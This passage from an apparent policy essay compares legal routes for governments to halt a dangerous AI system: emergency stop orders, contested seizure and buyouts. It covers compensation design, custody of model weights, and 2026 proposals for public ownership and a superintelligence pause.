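But if the system is safe, halting it causes needless losses. Suppose the owner and customers together lose $10 million for each day that a safe system is off. Officials acting within one day have little evidence, so assume a safe system stays off for 30 days before a review clears it, at a cost of $300 million. In the contested seizure, assume the court catches half of the mistaken seizures before officials take control, which halves the average cost to $150 million. During six months of buyout talks, the state has time to discover that the system is safe and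 drop the purchase, so the cost is zero.

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous:

expected cost = p × harm before the halt + (1 − p) × cost of stopping a safe system

| Route | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day order, review after 30 days | $297 million | $270 million | $151 million |
| One-month contested seizure | $153 million | $182 million | $308 million |
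| Six-month buyout | $163 million | $1,629 million | $8,145 million |
| One-day order, review after 7 days | $69 million | $63 million | $36 million |

When review is slow, the one-day order, though fastest, is better than the contested seizure only if officials think there is at least a 24 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. Below about 1 per cent, the buyout is the cheapest of the first three routes, mainly because it gives the state time to reconsider.

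Faster review would change this comparison the most. If someone can clear a safe system within a week, the one-day order costs the least in every column. The petition process in the AI Kill Switch Act would take about a week, but the Secretary would be reviewing the department's own order.

The result depends on the harm growing over time. If the system did a steady $1 million of harm a day, the buyout would cost $18 million at a 10 per cent probability, against $63 million for the order with a quick review. A government worried about a steady harm, such as biased lending decisions, has time to negotiate a buyout.

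The model's results also depend on the order working. If it failed one time in five and officials then needed 30 days to seize the machines, the average harm from a dangerous system would rise from $1 million to about $94 million. With a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, the order with a quick review would then cost about $72 million, still well below the cost of the seizure or the buyout.

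These figures exclude compensation because it shifts the loss from the owner to taxpayers without reducing it. However, owners who expect no compensation have more reason to fight the order.

### Stopping first and settling the price afterwards

The cases and the model both support stopping a system first and settling compensation later. American law already provides for this with ships and with land for roads. No statute does so for AI, and the June 2026 order included no claims procedure.

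Such a law could borrow most of its provisions from existing laws. Officials would issue a stop order for a short fixed period, and would take custody of the weights only if the company could not keep them safe. People able to test the model would review the order within days. The company could then claim its losses before an arbitration panel. In the 1984 pesticide case, the Supreme Court held that a company had to use the statute's arbitration procedure before suing the government for any shortfall, so Congress can probably require the same of AI developers.

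An advance payment would help the company survive the wait. Suppose the government estimates the loss at $40 million and, as under the shipping law, pays 75 per cent immediately. Two years later the panel awards $55 million. At the 6 per cent interest of the 1918 railway Act, the company would receive:

- $40 million × 75% = $30 million at once
- $55 million − $30 million = $25 million still owed after two years
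- $25 million × 6% × 2 years = $3 million in simple interest

The law would have to specify what the panel should assume when it values the model. If the panel assumed the model was already illegal, it could value almost any model at nothing, much as the valuer did with Northern Rock's shares. If it ignored the danger, taxpayers would pay the price of a safe product for an unsafe one. A fair middle course is to value the model at what a buyer who knew about the danger but not about the order would have paid.

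Payment could also depend on how the developer behaved, as it does for poultry farmers. A company whose model turns out to be safe would recover its full loss, while one that promptly reported a real danger might recover only its continuing costs. But a government that must pay for its mistakes has a reason not to admit them, so the officials who issued the order should not decide whether it was right.

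Owners also have to believe they will be compensated. Parliament cancelled Burmah Oil's claim after the company had won it in court, and an AI developer's lawyers would notice if Congress had set no money aside. The railway Act provided a $500 million fund.

Even a generous procedure would not persuade everyone. Some founders and researchers care more about finishing a project than about being paid for stopping, and many are already rich.

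### Custody, staff and missing copies

Seizing a model's weights gives them to a government that might use them. A model that can hack into power stations would interest any military, and in February 2026 the Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on Claude. This risk is a good reason to prefer a stop order when the company is trustworthy. If the government must take custody, a law could forbid officials to run the model except for safety tests, and require two keys to unlock it, one held by a court or a separate agency. Having to pay rent for any other use would also discourage officials, though perhaps not much, given the size of defence budgets.

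Seizing a company may also drive away its employees. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, writing as a former technical employee of a leading AI lab, imagines a government that forces Anthropic to comply step by step. Employees stop working late and start writing defensive paperwork. Three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors then lower their valuation of the company, which can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats. Officials end up controlling a lab that has fallen behind, because they could not seize the knowledge its researchers had never written down.

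The risk that researchers would leave is a strong argument against nationalising a lab to keep it ahead of China, but a much weaker one against halting a project, since a government that wants work to stop does not mind if it slows down. Researchers who left could still do harm by rebuilding the system for a rival or in another country, which is one of the outcomes jhallard considers. Officials could pay the few engineers whose help they needed to find copies of the system.

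jhallard thinks employees' power to resist is shrinking anyway as AI takes over research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, while one run by 15 executives with automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. An order to stop would be easier to enforce there. But fewer people would be in a position to warn the government that it needed to issue one.

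Copies of the model are the hardest problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer that deleted everything could not prove it to a foreign government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

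None of the three routes solves the problem of stolen copies. One technical answer is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere, but in 2025 Barnett and colleagues judged that this idea lacked even working prototypes. An incomplete halt still helps if the danger comes from millions of people using a model, because a copy on a few hidden chips can serve only a few of them. It helps far less if a single copy could design a weapon or build a more dangerous successor.

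### The 2026 debate on public ownership

Some politicians and writers want the state to own AI companies permanently. Few of them mainly want to halt a system, but their proposals would change who could order a halt and what it would cost.

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released a bill that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in new shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026). A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's stake. The tax would also apply to shares that a company issues later, according to the bill text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A company that has to separate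 its AI business from its other work would owe nothing until it had done so.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the plan is a taking, even if it is called a tax. Otherwise, he reasons, Congress could take half of anyone's house and call that a tax. Somin cites the 1982 cable-television case, in which a far smaller intrusion counted as a taking, and points out that Sanders openly wants control as well as revenue.

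Somin is probably right about a plan whose purpose is control. The raisin case supports him, because taking even part of the growers' crop required payment. But Congress has very broad power to tax and could undoubtedly demand a large sum in cash. The government could argue that handing over shares is just another way to pay a tax. It could also cite the AIG ruling to argue that any claim over diluted shares belongs to the company, not its shareholders.

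Government ownership would not necessarily make a halt easier, because a Treasury that owned half of an AI company would bear half of the lost profits whenever officials switched off the company's main product. Public directors might hear about dangers earlier than outsiders do, as Sanders could argue, but a regulator with inspectors could learn the same things without a financial interest in keeping the model on.

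The Trump administration was also considering stakes, acquired by agreement. Trump confirmed on 5 June that officials were discussing arrangements in which "pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI might donate shares to a fund for American households, and that White House officials had discussed the idea with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. By November the government had stakes in 40 companies in industries such as chips, minerals and nuclear energy. The first was 9.9 per cent of Intel, which made the government its largest shareholder. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy. The government paid for much of the Intel stake with grants it had already promised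 the company, so it is hard to say how freely Intel agreed.

Adam Thierer rejects both nationalisation and softer versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition would suffer. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This argument against government ownership of AI companies is compatible with a general law on emergency stop orders.

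The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes the opposite view, that the state should take the companies and that their owners "should get nothing". *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) answers readers who mistook an earlier column for a call to buy the companies out, as France did with large industries in the 1980s. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and thinks the state could use the Defense Production Act to take it.

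The Act no longer includes a requisition power, and even if it did, the Fifth Amendment would require payment for an outright transfer of ownership. France's experience is also a warning. In January 1982, its Constitutional Council rejected the government's first nationalisation law, partly because the compensation was too low.

Ackerman has a point that a buyout at full market price would reward a company for building something so dangerous that the state had to buy it. Paying only what an informed buyer would have paid removes most of that reward. But a government should sometimes pay an undeserved price anyway. In the delay model, paying $1 billion to an undeserving owner who stops today would cost far less than the $16 billion of harm done during six months of bargaining for a fairer price.

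Somin also warns about who will hold these powers next, and suggests that Sanders's supporters ask whether they want Trump to control the AI industry. This objection also applies to seizure and stop orders, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is some evidence for it. But officials relied on existing laws for both the supply-chain designation and the June order. A narrow statute with a defined trigger, a short time limit and quick review would give a vindictive official less discretion than those laws did, provided Congress also stopped officials from using the older laws in the same way.

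### The Sanders–Casar pause

Sanders also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities across most areas or could disempower humanity. It would also immediately pause work on advanced systems, which its summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department.

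The companies cannot control that end date. Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its head, so a slow or hostile Congress could turn the pause into a long ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals, a "corporate death penalty" for companies and supervised destruction of any superintelligence, but no compensation. A company that sued for its losses under the Fifth Amendment would probably fail because of the gold mine ruling. A pause on the whole industry would also avoid Justice Harlan's complaint about singling out a few owners.

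The main criticism is that the bill would stop safe systems. It also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that current models can automate research and hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw models people already use. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the list of traits makes that hard to guarantee.

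Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who back the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but wants a more measured approach. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI.

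### Whether governments could lose the ability to halt AI

Supporters of an early pause can also argue that waiting makes every later halt harder. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several ways governments could lose the option to halt AI. AI chips could spread to places nobody tracks. Developers could learn to train large models across many small sites. Someone could release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. The public and the economy could also come to depend on AI so heavily that no government would dare restrict it.

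Better training methods would also wear away any fixed limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Take a model that needs 10^25 operations today, exactly the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. In two years, the same ability might need:

- 10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 operations at the slow rate
- 10^25 ÷ 60² ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 operations at the fast rate

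Either figure is far below the threshold, so regulators would have to keep lowering it and watching smaller data centres.

The delay model assumes that a halt works equally well on day 1 and day 180, but by day 180 the system may have spread too far for anyone to halt it. This risk further weakens the case for a buyout.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. The recommended measures are well short of a ban. Governments would record where AI chips are, make developers report dangerous abilities, keep chip production concentrated in a few countries and develop ways to check what a data centre is running. Taken alone, the argument for acting early could justify a ban at almost any time, because the point of no return might always be close.

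Those measures would do much less harm than stopping a safe system by mistake, but chip makers would lose some sales to small buyers, and developers would have to let inspectors in. If governments cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing, the last resort in Barnett's plan is to switch them all off, including those running safe systems, and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they are off.
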